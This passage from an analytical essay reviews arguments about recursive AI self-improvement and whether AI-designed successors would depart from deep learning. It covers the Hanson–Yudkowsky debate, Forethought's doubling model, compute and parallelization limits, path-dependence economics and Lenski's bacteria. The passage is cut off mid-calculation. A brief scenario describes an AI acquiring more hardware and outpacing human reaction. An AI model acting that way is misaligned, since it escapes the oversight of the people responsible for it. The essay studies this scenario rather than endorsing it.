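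Hanson agreed that tools can help improve one another in cycles. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that spends millions on one such cycle, keeps the main improvements to itself and expects to become productive enough to dominate most industries. He doubted such plans because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

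Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a key insight. He thought even a look at modern software would have made little difference, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

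Yudkowsky answered that two factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. One was how much each success helps a competitor win the next, and the other was how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Hanson did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about self-improving AI, because his tools helped his team work but left their minds unchanged, whereas such an AI would change the designer. Hanson's claim about small insights doesn't depend on Engelbart, though. If good AI needs thousands of these insights, an AI would have to do the work of a whole community, and it is unclear whether many copies of one system could.

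### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question in economic terms, asking how large a return an AI gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He illustrated this with the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new ones. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, emerged immediately. If the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

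Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI.

- **k below 1.** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w). Reinvesting the proceeds hardly helps. If w is 1,000, the natural logarithm gives 6.908 the first time and 6.915 the second, and then the figure practically stops moving.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up economic growth gradually. No single system matters much, because the whole world economy contributes to AI research. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
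- **k far above 1.** An AI improves its own software or acquires more hardware, and becomes vastly more capable before people can react.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence for the last possibility from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence needed exponentially more search, later gains should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that people achieved everything since the invention of farming without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could.

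Yudkowsky called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is also subject to a selection effect, which he discusses, because any species that studies its own origins must come from a lineage in which natural selection found better brains. At most, the fossils suggest that better brains were not exponentially hard for natural selection to find, starting from apes. They don't measure how hard it is for researchers to find better AI. The gains also came within a single family of designs.

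### How much harder ideas become

The philosopher David Thorstad made a detailed case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper, Harris describes the hypothesis in much the same terms as Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad argued that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that much of the evidence is against it.

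Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points to fields such as computer chess, where performance improved at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in computing power.

The chip figures weaken the case for accelerating progress less than they seem to. Chip density doubled about every two years, so it rose about a millionfold over 40 years. If the number of researchers had risen in step with density, an 18-fold increase in difficulty would not have held them back. The number of AI researchers might rise in this way as AI improves. Progress can therefore accelerate while ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

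The chess example depends on the choice of scale. A steady gain in Elo rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning, because every 400 points multiply those odds by ten. Intelligence has no natural unit that would show which description is right. A more useful measure for this purpose is how much research a system can do.

### How long each doubling takes

Later models use that measure. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including architecture, training methods and data. Software doubles when the same hardware does twice as much cognitive work.

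Let r be the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. To double software once, cumulative research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI researchers also work twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the change in time:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

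If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, and a workforce twice as productive completes it in 0.71 times as long. The times then form a series with a finite sum:

1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4

In the model, infinitely many doublings fit within 3.4 times the length of the first. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and so takes twice as long. The dividing line between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down is r = 1. In the equation dA/dt = Aᵏ, given earlier for the growth of algorithms, k equals 2 − 1/r.

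Forethought supposes that the first doubling might take a month. With 30 days for the first, the formula gives these results:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings, in days | Software after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 30, 60, 120 | 13 times the starting level |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 40, 54 | 47 times |
| 1 | Equally long | 30, 30, 30 | About 4,600 times |
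| 2 | 29% shorter | 30, 21, 15 | Infinite by day 103 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12 | Infinite by day 82 |

No real process would reach the infinite values, because r must fall towards zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. The upper rows may matter more in practice, since software could improve more than tenfold in the first year even where progress fizzles out.

### What the estimates of r show

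Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on it. Forethought relies mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

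Forethought raised these figures for two reasons. Improvements in training multiply with improvements in how people use a finished model, such as better prompts, which might double r. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. Forethought's best guess was therefore about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed, whereas researchers had made all past discoveries while computing power was growing.

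These corrections are judgements, and each is large enough to change the predicted outcome from a fizzle to an explosion or the reverse. The ends of the final range are the two cases worked out above. Forethought considers a software explosion "at least decently likely" if social factors don't prevent it. The data behind the range are stronger evidence that both outcomes are possible than that either one is more likely.

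### Insights that pay only at scale

Computing power could limit the loop because researchers need it for experiments. A standard formula from economics describes how well one input can replace another. Let L be cognitive labour and K computing power, both relative to today's amounts:

rate of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term with L vanishes and the rate approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 2⁵, or 32, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar ceiling of about 30 times today's pace. Progress could not accelerate endlessly, but at that ceiling a year's worth of present progress would take about 12 days. With ρ = −1 the ceiling falls to 2. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour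 can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

Researchers might also learn more from each experiment. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But small experiments can miss improvements that appear only in large systems, and one analysis suggests that such improvements account for most past gains.

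In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could eventually explain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power.

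This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter most, and it conflicts with the account that efficiency grew largely through many small changes. It also helps the sceptics, because the insight paid off only as companies bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that capability is

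C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because T is still 10. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. A laboratory with fixed hardware would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

On this evidence, the transformer was the most valuable algorithmic change of the decade, and it was still a form of deep learning.

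### Whether many researchers are better than one

In the r model, doubling AI labour doubles the amount of research done. Trammell (2026) questions this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second factory with the same inputs makes as many goods as the first, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth very little.

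Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, goes further and argues that insight is serial, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the last. His model resembles Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the benefit of extra processors. If a share p of the work can be divided among N workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

When 90% of the work can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast.

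Liang built the model to describe how much human effort it takes to direct AI systems, and then applied it to self-improvement. He expects AI to automate the routine parts of AI research, such as tuning settings and running experiments at different scales. Developing new architectures and training paradigms consists almost entirely of making novel decisions, so faster thinking would speed it up but extra copies of an AI would not. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's serial thinking in under four days.

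The conclusion follows from the assumption that insight is serial, for which Liang offers little direct evidence. Scientists often test several rival ideas at once, and only the steps that depend on earlier results have to wait for them. Liang presents his model as a simplification and says that AI systems able to learn during a task would be most likely to prove it wrong.

Epoch's estimates of r also already include some of the penalty for parallel work, because they compare progress with the number of human researchers, who duplicate one another's work too. If doubling the workforce multiplies useful research by 2^λ, with λ below 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the last. With r = 2 and λ = ½, the explosion becomes steady exponential growth. But applying this penalty to Epoch's estimates would count it twice, unless AI researchers duplicate more work than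 people do. They might, since copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas.

### Whether the loop sustains itself now

The r model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

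return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last quantity, the effect of efficiency on capability, at 6.5. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

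Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The company's staff reported that using AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they expect the return to rise as models improve.

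The result is sensitive to the inputs. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is a factor of ten a year, not three. Using it would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the 9% observed. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the real gain was twofold, the 9% falls to about 4% per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate of progress. METR (2026), a note two of them wrote for an organization that measures AI capabilities, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

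An acceleration could also be temporary. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) respond to complaints that AI agents take only the low-hanging fruit by comparing an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit. Suppose that the cost of training a model divides equally between two processes and AI can improve only one. Making that process almost free almost halves the total cost, and progress then stops until AI can improve the other.

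### High returns from familiar designs

A value of r above 1 is evidence that software would improve quickly, but not that its designs would become strange, because r counts doublings whether they come from a new principle, better data or faster code. Forethought says that its analysis requires only "business as usual" improvements in software. With r = 2, ten doublings would take 3.3 times as long as the first and make software about a thousand times better, and all ten could come from refining the transformer.

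Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results can be checked with few resources, as when an agent makes an existing model run faster. They expect less help with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test. Liang's division between routine and novel work suggests the same pattern. If they are right, automated research would at first improve known designs much faster than it produced new kinds.

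The loop might still lead out of deep learning in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to score well on narrow tests might discover algorithms that learn from far less data and keep changing their weights during use. Forethought suggests that a hardware shortage might push AI researchers away from machine learning altogether, towards systems they design explicitly rather than train. This would be a radical break with current practice, but Forethought compares it to the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which specialists already know.

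Estimates of r from deep learning also provide little evidence about the returns in any other family of designs. Forethought cites a study of algorithms of all kinds, measured on large problems. Close to half of the families had hardly improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. A designer considering an unfamiliar family would not know in advance which group it belonged to. The designer would also have little reason to find out as long as refinements to the transformer kept doubling its performance every few months.

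## Whether successors can break with their starting point

The third premise is that a designer could reach an unfamiliar kind of design if it tried. That isn't obvious, because the designer's knowledge, tools and tests would all come from the family of designs it was trying to leave.

### Methods that can be extended

In his 2010 argument, Chalmers defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that people will build AI, that AI+ will follow soon afterwards, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a lack of motivation intervenes.

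The last step is Good's argument. The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation, which simulates a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought that direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning probably all qualified. With machine learning, he expected people to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process soon after the first success.

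This step doesn't require a break with the starting point, because extending a method means keeping it. Designers need a break when the method can't be extended any further. Chalmers suspected that enhanced human brains would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because the speed and structure of their biological core would eventually limit them. Designers would then have to remove the core or start again with something else. By the same reasoning, the further deep learning can be extended, the less its successors will need to abandon it.

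People write the training code for neural networks to be readable, and an AI that programs well can edit it, but nobody knows which weights to change to make a model reason better. A system that improves AI will therefore usually change the code and train a new network instead of editing its own weights. The new network can start from random weights, so it need not resemble its parent. Reusing the parent's weights saves a great deal of training, but it usually means keeping most of the parent's architecture.

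Chalmers also considered whether improvement by small steps might get stuck at a local maximum. He thought this unlikely because designs can vary in an enormous number of ways. If a design could vary in 100 independent directions, and each had an even chance of leading downhill, the chance that all 100 did would be (½)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. This calculation treats the design as a random point, but engineers have already tried many of the obvious changes to a mature design, and its parts depend on one another, so a change that would help in combination may do harm alone.

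His other answer was "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a promising region some distance away and goes straight to it. Training from scratch makes such a leap possible in AI because the versions in between never have to work, but the designer still has to identify the region. Chalmers allowed that some regions might be unreachable by either route, though he thought climbing and leaping together would lead far beyond human ability. The unreachable regions could include whole families of better designs.

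### The keyboard that stayed

A designer who can see a better design may still find that switching to it costs too much. Economists call this path dependence, the tendency of early choices to fix later ones even when a better option exists. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) provided the standard example. Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. Americans owned little more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival firms soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, held letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The industry was nevertheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

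David attributed this to three conditions:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter is worth little to an employer without typists who know its layout.
- **Economies of scale.** Every QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and every machine made the layout a better one to learn.
- **Quasi-irreversibility.** Typists could not cheaply unlearn what their fingers knew.

Makers could change a keyboard more and more cheaply, while the cost of retraining typists rose. They therefore adapted the machines to the people.

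David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the gains from switching to August Dvorak's rival layout covered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and restated their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, compared with 28% for 18 typists who practised on QWERTY. But the study measured the QWERTY group's initial speed as the average of the first four tests instead of the first test alone, which nearly halved the group's measured gain. According to a later researcher, Dvorak ran the study himself and owned the layout's patent. In a better-controlled government test in the 1950s, ten typists who retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day took well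 over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who trained on QWERTY.

These criticisms are convincing, and they make QWERTY a poor example of a whole industry stuck with a much worse design. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025) even argues that the layout was a deliberate and efficient design rather than an accident. David's mechanism could still have kept the layout in place. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that computer users can switch to Dvorak at almost no cost and rarely do, but they leave out retraining, which was central to David's explanation.

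In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people come to regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a feasible improvement exists and nobody makes it. Only the third counts as a market failure, and they found no convincing case of it in private markets. A very capable designer should also seldom pass up a feasible improvement, but it could easily make a choice it later regrets, since nobody can know the value of an undeveloped method. The argument's third premise fails in all three cases, even when keeping the early choice is efficient, because the better design goes unbuilt.

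### How small leads become permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled the process mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters start with a preference for A and half with a preference for B. They arrive in random order, and each takes whichever technology is then better for them and keeps it. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of earlier adopters. Someone who initially values A at a and B at b, with each earlier adoption adding r, will abandon A once

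n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r

Suppose the initial preference is worth 10 units to everyone and each adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. As long as neither technology leads by more than 10, all adopters follow their own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one at random. Once one technology leads by 11, both groups choose it and its lead can only grow. Reaching that point takes 121 adoptions on average. Each technology has an even chance of winning, and an observer who knew everyone's preferences but not their order of arrival could not predict which would win.

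Lock-in can also happen without randomness. Suppose that everyone has the same preferences, that A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adoption, and that B is worth 4 at first and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else. After ten adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next person, but B would have been worth 34 if those ten people had chosen it instead. A subsidy of slightly more than 6 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B, but persuading the eleventh would take more than 16.

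A new way of building AI may be in B's position. However, Arthur's adopters have to choose at once and ignore the benefits to later adopters, while an AI company that repeatedly improves its own systems would receive those later benefits itself. It could therefore accept a loss on B at first. Arthur suggested that a central authority might pay for such exploration. Looking ahead does not always help, though. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, notes that rational expectations about what others will adopt can make lock-in worse. For example, a chip maker that expects every laboratory to keep using transformers will design chips for transformers.

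Lock-in weakens if the technologies stop improving. Arthur found that when the gains from adoption run out, two technologies can share the market. Rival architectures would therefore have a better chance if the transformer reached a point where it could not be improved further.

### Running evolution again

Unlike economists studying the 1890s, biologists can repeat the process they study, by evolving bacteria in flasks. Since the late 1980s Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestor, and moved a sample of each into fresh medium every day. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which the ancestor could not use under these conditions. After 15 years one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, and the citrate-eaters came to dominate that population. *Innovation in an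 E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 30 years.

Those eleven populations kept improving in other ways. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations. Long, steady improvement is therefore not evidence that a lineage is approaching the biggest gain available to it.

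One population in twelve may have evolved citrate use by luck, if this requires a very rare mutation that could occur in any population at any time. Or the decisive mutation may help only bacteria that already carry certain earlier mutations. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that biologists use the word "contingency" for both cases, but uses it only for the second.

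The laboratory could test which explanation was right because it freezes samples of each population, and a thawed sample can resume evolving from where it left off. If luck were the whole explanation, early samples should produce citrate eaters as often as late ones. Zachary Blount and his colleagues in Lenski's group reported in 2008 that citrate use evolved again only in cultures started from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The original population had acquired the ability at around generation 31,500, so mutations from thousands of generations earlier had apparently made it more likely to evolve.

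Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question what the long wait shows about contingency. Their laboratory had reported in 2016 that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use within about 100 generations when experimenters select for it directly. That result is compatible with the long wait in Lenski's flasks, where a mutant with a slight ability to use citrate had to compete with relatives that were getting better at eating glucose. Leon and colleagues concluded that the innovation depended on a population keeping its potential to adapt until this competition subsided. When citrate is the main food, even a slight ability to use it gives an immediate advantage.

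What the bacteria could evolve under one test depended on their history, but a different test let the same ability evolve much sooner. An AI designer has more freedom because it can choose its own tests, make several changes at once and keep developing a promising design that fails at first. But if it keeps only the designs that score best today, it is in much the same position as Lenski's bacteria.

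### How long catching up takes

Suppose that a new method of building AI starts out 100 times less efficient than the mature one, so that it needs 100 times the computing power for the same result. Its efficiency doubles every 3 months, while the mature method's doubles every 6. To draw level, the new method must gain log₂ 100, or about 6.6 doublings, on its rival. It gains a third of a doubling a month and the mature method gains a sixth, so the time to catch up is

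t = log₂ 100 / (1/3 − 1/6) ≈ 40 months

or about 3.3 years. If all research ran ten times faster, it would take 4 months. The new method needs about 13 doublings in both cases, and somebody has to do the research behind each of them. Faster research shortens the wait but leaves the amount of work the same.

The result depends heavily on how much faster the new method improves:

| New method doubles every | Time to catch up at today's pace | With all research ten times faster |
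|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 4 months | 6.6 years | 8 months |
| 5 months | 16.6 years | 20 months |
| 6 months | Never | Never |

A shorter wait can make a switch worthwhile even if the work costs just as much. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states that the gain from the new technology, discounted to its present value, must exceed the cost of switching. Suppose switching costs $100 million now, the new method will be worth $150 million on the day it catches up, and investors discount future income by 20% a year. If catching up takes 3.3 years, the $150 million is worth about $82 million today, so they refuse. If it takes 4 months, the $150 million is worth about $141 million today, so they accept.

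The example assumes that AI speeds up work on both methods equally. It may help the mature method more, because developers can already test refinements to the transformer with few resources. If research on the mature method became ten times faster and research on the new one only five times faster, both would double every 0.6 months, and the gap would never close. If the new method's speed-up were any smaller, the gap would widen. Automated research could therefore strengthen lock-in even while it sped up progress overall.

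### Costs that machine designers escape and inherit

Retraining people was the main obstacle in David's account, and AI systems that design their successors would largely avoid it. Each typist in the government test needed more than 100 hours to regain her old speed on Dvorak, so retraining 10,000 typists would have taken over a million hours. If one AI system learns a new method, its developer can make any number of copies of the trained system.

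AI systems that design their successors also have no careers to protect. David's *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* applies the idea of lock-in to his own profession, and suggests that economists resist his approach partly because of what they have already invested in another way of thinking. An AI system has no such investment, though the company that owns it may have spent billions of dollars on the older method. Rewriting software should also become easy, since AI already writes much of the code at AI companies.

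Of the obstacles that would remain, chips are probably the hardest to avoid, because factories take years to build and present AI chips suit the operations that today's networks use most. Some of a new method's disadvantage may come from running on unsuitable chips. If they account for a factor of 10 in the example above, suitable chips would shorten the catch-up time from 40 months to 20. If research were ten times faster, suitable chips would save only 2 months, which would not justify waiting years for them. A faster designer therefore has more reason to look for designs that run well on the chips it already has.

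This would reverse the situation of the 1890s, when typewriter makers fitted the hardware to typists' knowledge because the hardware was easier to change. AIs designing their successors could easily change the knowledge but would have to fit it to the hardware.

Tests are easier to replace than chips, but a designer first has to notice that a test is misleading. In the worked example, a designer who tests present efficiency would reject the new method for 40 months, while one who tests how fast each method improves would favour it from the start. The second test can also mislead, because a young method may improve quickly only until the easy gains run out.

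Data constrains a designer less. Almost any learning system can use human text, so a new method could start with the same text as the old one. The exception is a method that learns by acting in the physical world. It would have to collect much of its own data, and faster research does not speed up that collection.

The designer's training could be a less visible constraint. An AI system learns how to design AI from human papers and code, and the recent ones are mostly about deep learning. Copies of the system would share its habits and might all pass over the same alternatives, like the adopters with identical preferences in Arthur's model. However, the company can easily address this by training designers on different material or telling some of the copies to work on other approaches.

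Human papers also describe many methods that the field dropped. Arthur reasoned that if technologies improve with use, we should expect that some abandoned ones would have been just as good with equal development. He thought the steam car might be an example, since petrol cars gained their decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Machine designers could give AI's abandoned methods the years of development they never received. This may be the easiest way for them to leave deep learning, since they would know where to look, but specialists could find the resulting designs in old textbooks.

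## How the argument changed once deep learning succeeded

Until about 2012, deep learning was itself nearly abandoned. That year AlexNet, a deep network, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks soon led in speech recognition and translation too. Writers on successor designs could now ask whether deep learning systems, which specialists already knew, might take over AI research, and whether the systems they designed would still be deep learning.

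### Bostrom's seed AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when deep networks could label photographs but could not hold much of a conversation or write a useful program. He treated neural networks as one approach among several. His discussion of self-improvement centres on the "seed AI", a system able to improve its own architecture. At first it might progress mainly through trial and error, gathering information, or help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to devise new algorithms, and each version of the system could design a better successor.

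Bostrom expected most AIs to be "extremely alien" compared with living minds. An AI would probably have a different cognitive architecture, different strengths and weaknesses, and possibly goals that no person would have. Today's language models fit much of this description, although their design is familiar. The fifth premise is that the better designs lie outside the families people know. A seed AI's later versions might satisfy it because the architecture itself changes, but Bostrom did not try to predict what principles they would use.

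He did analyse how fast they would improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that people contribute 1 unit of effort, the system contributes as many units as its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at 10. Intelligence then grows at a rate of (1 + I)/10. As I rises from 0.1 to 9, the system's share of the effort rises from about 9% to 90%, and the growth rate rises from 0.11 to 1. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point beyond which the system supplies most of the effort, which here is I = 1.

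The equation has no term for the type of system. A seed AI that kept rewriting its architecture and one that kept training larger transformers would improve equally fast if they had the same optimization power and recalcitrance.

### Human-level AI without new principles

In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what he called prosaic AI, meaning human-level AI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the quick judgements people make without deliberation. Simple mechanisms for memory and attention might extend the network, and some form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, might teach the whole system to think at a human level. He wanted safety researchers to study this case because they could start with existing methods, whereas nobody could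 yet experiment on an undiscovered kind of AI.

Today's reasoning models follow much of this outline, so the idea has held up well. But Christiano was describing the first human-level systems, while Good asked what such systems would design.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a historical reason to expect continuity between current and later AI designs. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Chess programs that relied on deep search beat programs that encoded human knowledge of the game, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. If he is right, later AI might need few new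 principles, because most of the improvement would come from cheaper computing.

Recent growth only partly fits this account. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for combined growth of about 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of that growth, and cheaper hardware and higher spending on it for 55%. Genewein and colleagues also object that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from design changes that made the search more efficient, such as learned estimates of which positions are promising.

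Sutton's lesson does not favour language models in particular. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticized them for imitating what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He would replace them with systems that learn from experience. That would break with current practice, but specialists would still recognize the result as reinforcement learning, a field whose standard textbook Sutton co-wrote.

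Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, disputed the design-space argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that the range of likely designs for powerful AI in the near future is surprisingly small, however many minds are possible, because few learning processes can build a capable mind under real conditions. He also thought that a network's abilities depend much more on its training data than on its architecture. If so, an AI designing its successor would gain more from better data than from a new architecture, and humans would still recognize the design.

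This argument is more convincing about what a network learns than about how much compute it needs to learn it. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so architecture matters a great deal to a company with a limited budget. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems can edit their own designs quickly and in detail, which humans could never do with theirs, so design changes may contribute more to AI's progress than they did to recent human progress.

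The training data may not keep coming mainly from people, either. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already train models on the models' own attempts, using automatic checks to determine which ones succeed. Different architectures may learn similar things partly because they all learn from text that people wrote. If successors learn mainly from data that machines produce, what they learn could become increasingly unfamiliar to humans even if their architecture does not change.

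### From one machine to a research industry

François Chollet, a deep learning researcher then at Google, denied that an intelligence explosion would happen. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always specialized for some environment and that a better brain alone brings limited gains, because most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions. He wrote that no individual has designed anything more intelligent than a person, and that if this ever happens, it will be the achievement of a whole civilization. Chollet added that science already improves itself recursively, since its discoveries provide tools for further research. Yet he judged that it has advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the effort going into it has grown exponentially.

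Yudkowsky replied the same year that human intelligence is general enough for practical purposes, because people outperform chimpanzees in many environments that neither species evolved for. Chollet's point about civilization is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a single machine, however clever, could not design a smarter successor alone.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a way around this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He treated AI research as a collection of tasks, such as proposing architectures, preparing data, training models and testing them. Separate AI services could each perform one task with limited time and resources, and better services would help develop the next generation. Drexler thought this recursive process was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, but it would not require any single system to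 rewrite itself or have goals of its own.

Current practice resembles this more than it resembles a seed AI. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. They also estimate how large an automated research community could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text), and models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The result is

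10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

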